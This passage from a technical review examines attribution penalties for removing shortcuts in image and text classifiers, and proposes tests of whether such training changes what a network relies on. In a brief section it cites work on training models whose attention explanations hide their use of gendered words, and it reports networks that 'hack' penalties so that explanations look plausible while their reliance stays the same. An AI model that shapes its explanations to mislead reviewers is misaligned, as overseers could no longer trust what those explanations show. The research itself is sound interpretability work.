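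The paper describes many of the gains on new sources, but none of those on the original sources, as statistically significant. Its printed averages and standard deviations don't fully support this. Applied to those figures, the paper's stated test gives p-values of about 0.12 to 0.15 for the absolute-difference loss with gradient × input on the three new review sources, because the unpenalised runs varied so much. For the ranking loss on inference, it gives about 0.03 on the new source and 0.02 on the original one. The inference result is stronger evidence and did not reduce in-distribution accuracy, but it is also one of the best of 18 combinations.

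Marking every word that appears in a sentiment dictionary worked about as well on new reviews as having people annotate each text. With gradient × input and the absolute-difference loss, accuracy on the new film reviews was 95.8% with the dictionary and 95.5% with annotations. The dictionary did worse on artificial sentences that test specific skills, such as handling negation.

### Robustness to attacks

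Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Defense*, report that a similar penalty protects image classifiers against adversarial attacks without compromising accuracy on clean images. Their method uses LIME explanations to find inputs that look spurious. It hides those inputs, penalises their gradients, and trains on attacked images.

The attacks change each pixel by at most ε. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under a one-step attack rose from 54.3% to 72.6% at ε = 0.01 and from 22.0% to 50.1% at ε = 0.03. Under a stronger attack that takes repeated steps, accuracy rose from 44.1% to 71.4% at ε = 0.01.

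The claim about clean images has much less support. The paper doesn't report either network's clean accuracy in the text or the results table, and it claims no loss in the introduction but "minimal loss" in the conclusion. The robustness gain also can't be attributed to the penalty, because training on attacked images is itself a standard defence, the baseline apparently lacked it, and no experiment removes one component at a time.

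Under the one-step attack at ε = 0.01, the refined network averaged 87.2% accuracy on images with added noise, blur or simulated weather, but only 72.6% on the uncorrupted images. Corruption should make the task harder, so the two experiments probably differed in some way that the paper doesn't explain.

*Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) combines similar methods and does measure clean accuracy on images from new sources. Explanation guidance didn't always raise that accuracy. The paper suggests that attributions may be too noisy in cluttered scenes, and that requiring consistent explanations makes a network less flexible when the core features differ between sources.

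### Group labels instead of masks

Another way to deal with a shortcut is to label each training image with the shortcut's value, such as whether a watermark is strong or faint. Together with the class, this sorts the images into groups. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) then minimises the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_\theta\, \max_g\, \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{n \in g} \ell\big(f(x_n;\theta),\, y_n\big)$$

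where $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$. Last-layer retraining keeps everything the network has learned except its final layer, and refits that layer on equal numbers from each group. It assumes that the network already detects the core features and merely gives them too little weight.

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender compared these methods with the concept-direction penalty of Dreyer and colleagues. They used nine datasets with shortcuts such as watermarks, the colour of tissue slides from different hospitals, and the size of ovarian follicles. Eight of the datasets had only 800 training images, with as few as 8 in the smallest group. Averaging their results over the nine datasets gives the following:

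| Correction | Mean accuracy over groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| Removing the concept's direction | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| Concept-direction penalty | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| Counterfactual images | 84.1% | 63.4% |

The penalty beat last-layer retraining on seven datasets and Group DRO on eight. The counterfactual method did better still. It generates altered images that change the network's prediction, then adds to the training set those whose true class has stayed the same. But this requires a way to judge whether the true class has changed, and these experiments used a network trained on balanced data for that.

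The comparison puts last-layer retraining at a disadvantage. Its developers recommend fresh data for the refit, but Delzer and Bender reused training images, most of which the network already classified perfectly. On eight datasets, this left 32 images in all. On the follicles, where each group had 93 images, retraining reached a mean accuracy of 82.7%, compared with 79.8% for the penalty. Group DRO also performs poorly when a network can memorise a small group, because that group's training loss is then close to zero and no longer affects training.

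The penalty's lead over last-layer retraining is also uncertain, because the penalty's settings came from an extensive search while last-layer retraining used fixed settings. Validation sets with two images in the smallest group are a poor basis for choosing settings, and each dataset had only one starting network.

The concept penalty uses the same shortcut labels as the group methods, so this comparison is more about training methods than annotations. When Delzer and Bender clustered heat maps automatically to get the labels, they found no usable labels for four of the datasets. On the follicle dataset, mean accuracy with the penalty fell to 68.8%, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%.

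Whether masks or group labels are more useful depends on the data. Group methods need some training examples in which the shortcut fails. The decoy datasets have none, because the square's shade always matches the class, but a mask over the square still works. Group labels can separate the colour of a tissue slide from the tissue, which a mask can't do.

### Gains and losses across benchmarks

When a distribution shift breaks the link between a shortcut and the label, ignoring the shortcut shouldn't reduce accuracy. A method that loses accuracy both in-distribution and under such a shift has therefore probably damaged the core features. Several rows in the table below show this pattern, including three with a gradient penalty or ActDiff on real images. On the tagged knee X-rays, by contrast, accuracy falls sharply in-distribution but rises even more under the shift.

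The penalties improve accuracy most when researchers planted the shortcut themselves and it predicts the label almost perfectly in training but fails completely in testing. Gains on natural images and text are mostly smaller. Gains are probably inflated where researchers chose λ using shifted data, as Zhang and colleagues and Dembinsky and colleagues did.

Changes are in percentage points of accuracy unless the table gives another unit.

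| Shortcut | Method | Source | Change in-distribution | Change under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey squares on clothing pictures | 2017 gradient penalty | *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* | −0.8 (training images) | +31.1 |
| Grey squares on clothing pictures | CDEP | *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* | −9.7 (training images) | +18.4 |
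| Text tags on knee X-rays | Activation penalty | Zhang and colleagues | Error up 0.593 grades | Error down 1.034 grades |
| Brightness of hand X-rays | Concept-direction penalty | Dreyer and colleagues | 0.0 (images without the shortcut) | +27.9 |
| Source of heart X-rays | GradMask, λ = 1 | Viviano and colleagues | +0.02 AUC | +0.10 AUC |
| View in pneumonia X-rays | ActDiff, λ = 1 | Viviano and colleagues | −0.09 AUC | −0.04 AUC |
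| Coloured patches on skin images | CDEP | *Interpretations are useful* | +0.01 AUC | +0.02 AUC |
| Coloured patches on skin images | 2017 gradient penalty | *Interpretations are useful* | −0.07 AUC | −0.12 AUC |
| Identity terms in comments | Integrated-gradients penalty | Liu and Avci | +0.024 F1 | +0.067 AUC (template sentences) |
| Surroundings of objects, 1,000 classes | Gradient penalty and noise | Singla and colleagues | +0.6 | +11.9 (noise outside the core region) |
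| Surroundings of objects, six classes | Gradient penalty | Heo and colleagues | −8.1 | −5.3 (noise on irrelevant regions) |
| Surroundings of objects, six classes | Gradient penalty and worst-case search | Heo and colleagues | −1.8 | +6.3 (noise on irrelevant regions) |
| None identified, sentence inference | Gradient × input, ranking loss | *ER-Test* | +2.9 points of F1 | +9.1 points of F1 |
| Patches, backgrounds and tints | Attribution penalties | Dembinsky and colleagues | Often zero or negative | At most +1.6 on average |
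| Patches, backgrounds and tints | Training on the foreground alone | Dembinsky and colleagues | Often zero or negative | Up to +4.8 on average |

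## Whether the network changes what it relies on

An attribution penalty can be low at the end of training because the network relies less on the unwanted feature, or because its attributions changed while its reliance stayed the same. A very small network shows how the second can happen.

Suppose a sentence has two words, a core word with value $c$ and a shortcut word with value $s$. The network has two attention layers, and each one replaces the value at every position with a weighted average of the values at all positions. The lower layer computes

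$$h_1 = 0.2\,c + 0.8\,s, \qquad h_2 = s$$

The top layer puts a weight of 1 on the core word's position and 0 on the shortcut word's position, so the output is $h_1$.

Changing the shortcut $s$ from 0 to 1 moves the output by 0.8, while the same change in the core feature $c$ moves it by only 0.2. The top layer attends only to the core word, but the lower layer has already mixed the shortcut into that word's position. A heat map of the top layer's attention therefore misses the shortcut, and a penalty on attention to the shortcut word is zero.

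Attention rollout detects the mixing because it multiplies the weights of both layers together, which gives the shortcut word a score of $1 \times 0.8 + 0 \times 1 = 0.8$. Changing the top-layer weights alone cannot bring this score below 0.8, so a penalty on it pushes training to change the lower layer.

Real language models heavily mix information from different words. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) estimated how much each input word contributes to the hidden vectors of the language model BERT. After the first layer, a word's own input accounts for a median of 30.6% of the vector at its position. This share falls in deeper layers, although the word usually remains the largest single contributor. Researchers can deliberately exploit this mixing when they train a model. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and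 colleagues (2019) trained classifiers that put almost no attention on gendered words but still used them. Ghitu and colleagues cite evidence that gradient attributions can also change while the predictions stay the same.

### Attributions that the penalty did not target

Ferreira and colleagues looked for this problem in their film-review classifiers. During training, they penalised either top-layer attention, attention rollout, or each input multiplied by its gradient. They then explained the trained networks with all three measures and with other methods not used in training. Two of those other methods, ALTI and DecompX, track each word's contribution through all the layers.

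The table shows the plausibility of each kind of attribution on reviews from the original source, averaged over 15 runs. Plausibility is the AUC for ranking marked words above unmarked ones, so random ranking gives 50%. "Bound" means that training had to bring the penalty close to its lowest attainable value.

| Penalised measure | Attention | Rollout | Input × gradient | ALTI | DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
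| None | 35.6% | 27.9% | 50.7% | 59.0% | 57.5% |
| Attention, fixed λ | 78.6% | 27.9% | 50.6% | 64.5% | 57.8% |
| Rollout, fixed λ | 37.0% | 28.7% | 50.8% | 60.2% | 57.4% |
| Input × gradient, fixed λ | 44.6% | 27.6% | 53.8% | 61.7% | 57.6% |
| Attention, bound | 87.6% | 28.2% | 51.5% | 68.3% | 56.8% |
| Rollout, bound | 63.2% | 89.1% | 67.6% | 87.9% | 81.3% |
| Input × gradient, bound | 63.9% | 42.9% | 81.5% | 74.8% | 64.8% |

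Penalising attention at a fixed λ raised the plausibility of attention from 35.6% to 78.6% but changed the plausibility of rollout, input × gradient and DecompX by at most 0.3 points. Only the top layer's attributions became more plausible. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the networks "hack" the penalty by keeping the implausible computation in lower layers, as in the two-word example.

ALTI rises from 59.0% to 64.5%, which is a small increase but almost six standard errors, so it isn't noise. However, it may only reflect the altered top layer, which ALTI includes in its calculation.

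A stricter penalty on attention didn't help, since DecompX stayed at 56.8% even under the bound. Penalising rollout under the bound changed every measure and raised DecompX to 81.3%. The result therefore depends on which measure the penalty uses as well as how strong it is. The effect was weaker on unfamiliar text. On 50 business reviews, DecompX rose only from 60.3% to 67.9% for the same networks.

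The networks whose attributions changed throughout also became less accurate. The table gives F1 scores on the original source and on four new ones.

| Penalised measure | Original source | Movies | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 91.0% | 91.2% | 94.4% | 83.9% |
| Attention, fixed λ | 94.3% | 93.1% | 91.9% | 95.1% | 84.1% |
| Attention, bound | 94.5% | 90.6% | 90.7% | 94.5% | 83.4% |
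| Rollout, bound | 91.1% | 89.6% | 89.2% | 92.4% | 81.4% |
| Input × gradient, bound | 91.6% | 75.8% | 83.4% | 89.0% | 80.0% |

The rollout result is better evidence than the fall from 91.0% to 75.8% on Movies, because the rollout scores fell on all five sources and varied much less between runs. The Movies result is the most dramatic, but its standard deviation between runs was 15 points, and the method used often failed to reduce both losses.

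If the network's reliance on the marked words barely changed, greater reliance on them can't explain the gains from penalising attention at a fixed λ. The largest gain, 2.1 points on Movies, is only about 1.6 standard errors. Ferreira and colleagues attribute much of the average improvement to fewer runs that do badly on new sources.

The experiment doesn't show whether relying on the marked words makes a classifier worse, because the penalty also requires the attribution to be spread evenly over them. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) gives an example from the same dataset in which the marked words are "the greatest family-oriented". If these count as three words, the target is one third each. A network that relies on "greatest" alone would differ from the target by $\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{3} = \frac{4}{3}$ in total, while a network that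 relies on a single unmarked word would differ by 2, the maximum. Relying on "greatest" is sensible but still gets two-thirds of the maximum penalty, so a strict bound forces the network to use words such as "the" as well. A looser bound, or a target that only limits the unmarked words, might harm the classifier less.

The evidence on reliance itself also has a gap. Ferreira and colleagues compared attributions with other attributions, and they tested the attribution methods by removing words, but only on the unpenalised networks. ALTI and DecompX did best in that test, but nobody checked whether they still do after training with a penalty. Ferreira and colleagues also note that they studied one task and one pretrained model, and that ALTI and DecompX were too slow or needed too much memory for long reviews.

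### Choosing between runs

The 15 runs differ widely on new sources, and neither accuracy nor plausibility on the original source predicts which runs will do well. Ferreira and colleagues also measured plausibility on the new texts, using the marked words in Movies and in their 50 business reviews, but that didn't predict which runs classified those texts well either. Annotating the relevant words in new texts is therefore a poor substitute for labelling the texts and measuring accuracy.

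### A benchmark with known shortcuts

Nobody knows exactly which words a text classifier should use. Dembinsky and colleagues avoided this problem with their images of clothing on small colour photographs, where they controlled both the core feature and the shortcut. The task was to identify which of ten kinds of clothing an image showed. The shortcut was a coloured square in the upper-left corner, the subject of the background photograph, or a tint over the whole image. It matched the clothing in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training images.

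Two kinds of network were trained, a convolutional network (ResNet18) from scratch and a pretrained vision transformer. The four objectives came from *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022), a method for training networks to answer questions about images.

| Objective | Term added to the loss |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Cross-entropy on a copy of the image that shows only the object |
| Uncertainty | Distance between a uniform guess and the output when the object is covered |
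| Invariance | Share of the attribution that falls outside the object |
| Alignment | One minus the cosine similarity between the attribution map and the object's mask |

Sufficiency and uncertainty change what the network sees during training. Invariance and alignment penalise attributions, in this case plain input gradients.

Training on foreground-only images (sufficiency) raised accuracy on images with random shortcuts by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, compared with at most 1.6 for the attribution penalties. Both figures are probably somewhat too high, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose λ on the test images. The gains were largest where the unguided network relied most on the shortcut, and accuracy on images without a shortcut did not rise noticeably. The uncertainty objective rarely helped. Combining all four objectives worked for some of the square patches, but it often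 lowered in-distribution accuracy more than the single objectives did. The researchers tuned the four weights separately, which may have put the combination at a disadvantage.

### The foreground-preference test

Better accuracy with random shortcuts is already evidence of changed reliance, but a network can also gain accuracy by recognising clothing better while using the shortcut as before. Dembinsky and colleagues therefore tested each network on two kinds of artificial image. One shows the clothing on a plain background in the dataset's average colour. The other shows only the shortcut, which always matches the correct class. The foreground preference is the difference in accuracy:

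$$\Phi = A_{\text{foreground}} - A_{\text{shortcut}}$$

A network that scores 50% on clothing alone and 90% on shortcuts alone has a foreground preference of −40 points. If training changes these scores to 60% and 70%, the preference rises to −10 points. The network then relies on clothing more than before but still scores higher on shortcuts.

The unguided ResNet18 did better with the square than with the clothing at all three correlation strengths. With backgrounds and tints, it relied more on the clothing when the correlation was weak and shifted towards the shortcut as the correlation grew. The sufficiency term shifted reliance towards the clothing most reliably, mainly with squares and strongly correlated backgrounds. The invariance and alignment terms had smaller and less consistent effects.

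This comparison favours sufficiency more than it should, because sufficiency trains the network on images built in the same way as the foreground-only images that make up half of the test. Uncertainty has a similar advantage in the other half, because it trains the network to guess when no clothing is visible. A network could learn to do that and still follow the shortcut whenever clothing is present. This may be why uncertainty sometimes lowered shortcut-only accuracy but rarely improved accuracy on whole images. The gains from sufficiency are more convincing because they also appear on whole images with random shortcuts.

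**Colour casts.** All the objectives had weaker or less consistent effects on tints. Cutting out the background removes a square and most of a background cue, but it leaves the tint on the clothing. Attribution penalties face the same problem, since a network could detect the tint from the clothing's pixels. The attribution map would then look ideal, with all the attribution on the object, even though the prediction depended only on the tint. The attribution penalties came closer to matching sufficiency on tints, but mainly because sufficiency did worse.

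### More plausible, but not always more faithful

The attribution penalties shifted the attribution, which is what their losses directly reward. Invariance and alignment increased the clothing's share of the attribution by up to 14 percentage points, averaged over settings. Sufficiency increased it less, although it changed behaviour the most.

Dembinsky and colleagues checked six attribution methods. The improvement carried over from plain gradients to two related methods, integrated gradients and an average over noisy copies of the image. It was weaker and less consistent for three methods that alter the image and record how the output changes. These three test reliance more directly, so the network's reliance may have changed less than the gradients suggest. Ferreira and colleagues found a similar pattern in text, where the penalised measure improved far more than most others.

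Dembinsky and colleagues measured fidelity by deleting parts of the image in order of importance. At each step $i$ of $n$, they recorded whether the network still gave its original answer (1) or not (0). Let $M_i$ be the result when the most important parts go first, and $L_i$ the result when the least important go first. The score is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(L_i - M_i), \qquad w_i = \left(1 - \frac{i-1}{n}\right)^3$$

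With a good map, the answer should change quickly when deletions run in one order and slowly when they run in the other. The cubic weights make the early deletions count most.

An image with four regions shows why this score can fall as behaviour improves. One region holds the clothing, one holds the square, and two are empty. The clothing and the square indicate the same class. With four steps, the weights are 1, 0.42, 0.125 and 0.016.

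| What the network uses | Order in the map | Most important first | Least important first | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the square | Square first | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1.55 |
| Only the square | Clothing first, square last | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −1.55 |
| Clothing, or the square if no clothing is visible | Clothing first, then square | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.55 |

In the top row, the fidelity score is at its maximum even though the network relies entirely on the shortcut, because fidelity measures only whether the map describes the network correctly. In the middle row, training has changed the map but not what the network relies on, and the score shows this.

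The network in the bottom row is the best of the three, because it classifies by the clothing whenever it can. Its map is also correct, but its fidelity score is lower than that of the network in the top row, because it can still reach the same answer from one region when the other is removed. No other map would score higher for this network. A fall in fidelity can therefore mean that the map has become misleading, or that the network now has two sources of evidence.

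This kind of fall occurred in real networks. With backgrounds that matched the class 95% of the time, sufficiency improved ResNet18's accuracy on random backgrounds and its foreground preference, but fidelity fell for all six attribution methods. With squares that matched the class equally often, the combined objective improved accuracy, foreground preference and plausibility, but fidelity fell again. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training moved the attributions towards the clothing further than it moved the network's behaviour. Another possible explanation is that there were two sources of evidence, and the fidelity score can't distinguish between the two explanations.

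Fidelity rose more often for the vision transformer, where it had started lower in several settings. Invariance and alignment also sometimes raised fidelity for gradient-based attributions in ResNet18, but not consistently enough to rank the objectives.

### The case for attribution penalties

Despite these results, attribution penalties can change what a network relies on. In the original experiments by Ross and colleagues, the network trained on flower and tumour measurements was almost as accurate after they removed the flower measurements. The question is when to expect such a change.

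Ying and colleagues had more success with the same four objectives than Dembinsky and colleagues did. In their main experiment, a network answered questions about artificial scenes, and the masks marked exactly which objects mattered. On a test set with a different mix of question types, accuracy was 36.8% with ordinary training, 41.6% with alignment alone, 40.9% with sufficiency alone and 43.8% with the full method. Accuracy fell to 33.3% when the full method used random masks, so the gain depended on what the masks marked.

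Alignment did slightly better than sufficiency here, the reverse of the result with clothing, possibly because the network's inputs were descriptions of whole objects, not pixels, so each attribution belonged to something meaningful. Training on randomly chosen regions, which needs no annotation, reached 39.1% and so achieved more than half of the gain from sufficiency.

Ying and colleagues then compared about four million individual predictions. Where fidelity was high, about 90% of predictions with the most plausible attributions were right, compared with about 12.5% of those with the least plausible. Where fidelity was low, plausibility had almost no relation to accuracy. However, a network's average plausibility is a poor guide to its overall accuracy. The full method had the highest accuracy but lower plausibility than ordinary training (a rank correlation with the masks of 0.23, against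 0.29). Ying and colleagues also caution that the relation between plausibility and accuracy in individual predictions may not be causal.

Physics can provide better-grounded masks. Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2025), in *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, trained networks to find the tip of a crack in metal from measurements of how the surface moves. Unguided networks often relied on the path behind the tip, where the measurements contain artefacts. The researchers calculated the stress around the tip from a standard formula and trained the network to match its attributions to the area of high stress. As controls, they trained other networks to match misleading targets in the corners of the image.

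They had no labels for the data from new experiments, so they measured how often the network marked exactly one connected region. The last column gives a fidelity measure (lower is better) on the original data before and after the attribution training. Each row averages ten runs.

| Target for the attributions | One region, most different experiment | Fidelity measure, before and after |
|---|---|---|
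| None | 0.86 | 0.60 / 0.60 |
| High-stress area, all or nothing | 0.94 | 0.51 / 0.36 |
| High-stress area, graded | 0.67 | 0.47 / 0.31 |
| Misleading square in a corner | 0.78 | 0.47 / 0.59 |
| Misleading gradients in two corners | 0.85 | 0.52 / 0.55 |

The all-or-nothing target improved both measures, and Dembinsky and colleagues cite this work as evidence that attribution penalties can help when the masks reflect how the data arise. But with the graded target, which comes from the same stress field, fidelity improved while the network did worse on the new experiment than it did without guidance. A good physical basis for the mask is evidently not enough. The score on the new experiment also doesn't measure whether the region is in the right place. Talies and colleagues note that they picked each network at its best validation loss, so the figures on the validation data show peak performance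 rather than the performance a user should expect.

The other condition is that the measure spans the whole network. Penalising rollout under a strict bound changed every attribution that Ferreira and colleagues examined, whereas penalising top-layer attention mostly changed attention. Even when the measure spans the whole network, the network may not change what it relies on. The input gradient passes through every layer, but in Zhang and colleagues' knee X-rays, a network with small gradients on the text tag still relied heavily on the tag. Dembinsky and colleagues used only plain gradients in their penalties and only artificial shortcuts in their images, and they acknowledge that other training signals or natural shortcuts could give different results.

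### Tests to run

Most of these tests need no new training, and the most direct one comes first.

1. **Change the shortcut and leave everything else alone.** Give each test image another image's background, tint or tag, then record the drop in accuracy and the share of predictions that change. Swapping in a real value keeps the image realistic, which deleting the feature may not do. The swap has to include every copy of the shortcut. In the linear model with an unmasked copy, changing only the masked input would have no effect on the output, although the model still relied on the shortcut.

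2. **Change the core feature too.** A network that has become insensitive to everything also passes the shortcut test. Scrambling the core feature should lower accuracy sharply, and if it doesn't, the network is getting its answers from somewhere else. In the horse and dog photographs that Shao and colleagues used, a network with cleaner heat maps still reached 76% accuracy from the region it was supposed to ignore.

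3. **Show the core feature and the shortcut separately.** This is the foreground-preference test, and it works best if training didn't include similar cut-out images. Results on incomplete inputs need care. Kamp and colleagues compared the probability that language models gave the correct label for a full text and for its marked words alone. Across their tasks, the context tended to help BERT but to hurt the newer ModernBERT. They suggest that the models may simply react differently to broken sentences. Trying more than one way of hiding the rest of the input shows how much the result depends on that choice.

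4. **Compute an attribution that the penalty did not use.** It should come from a different family, such as one that covers parts of the input and records the change in output. If only the penalised attribution has improved, the network has probably found a way around the penalty. If the others improve as well, that is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a swap.

5. **Train again with random masks.** They should cover about as much of the input as the real masks, and λ should get the same amount of tuning. *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) applied this control to two methods for answering questions about images. The methods were supposed to work by directing networks to the regions people had marked, but accuracy still improved with random regions, even when these changed on every pass through the data. Such a gain comes from a general effect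 on training and says nothing about the masks.

6. **Measure accuracy on data in which the shortcut fails, over several runs.** The other tests can't replace this. Ying and colleagues computed three of them on in-distribution data: accuracy with only the relevant regions visible, stability when irrelevant regions change, and uncertainty when the relevant regions are missing. In-distribution accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.86 with shifted accuracy across networks, and adding the three tests didn't raise it. In-distribution accuracy would be a much worse guide to a strong shortcut, because on the clothing images it rose as shifted accuracy fell. The shifted data should be separate from any data used to choose λ.
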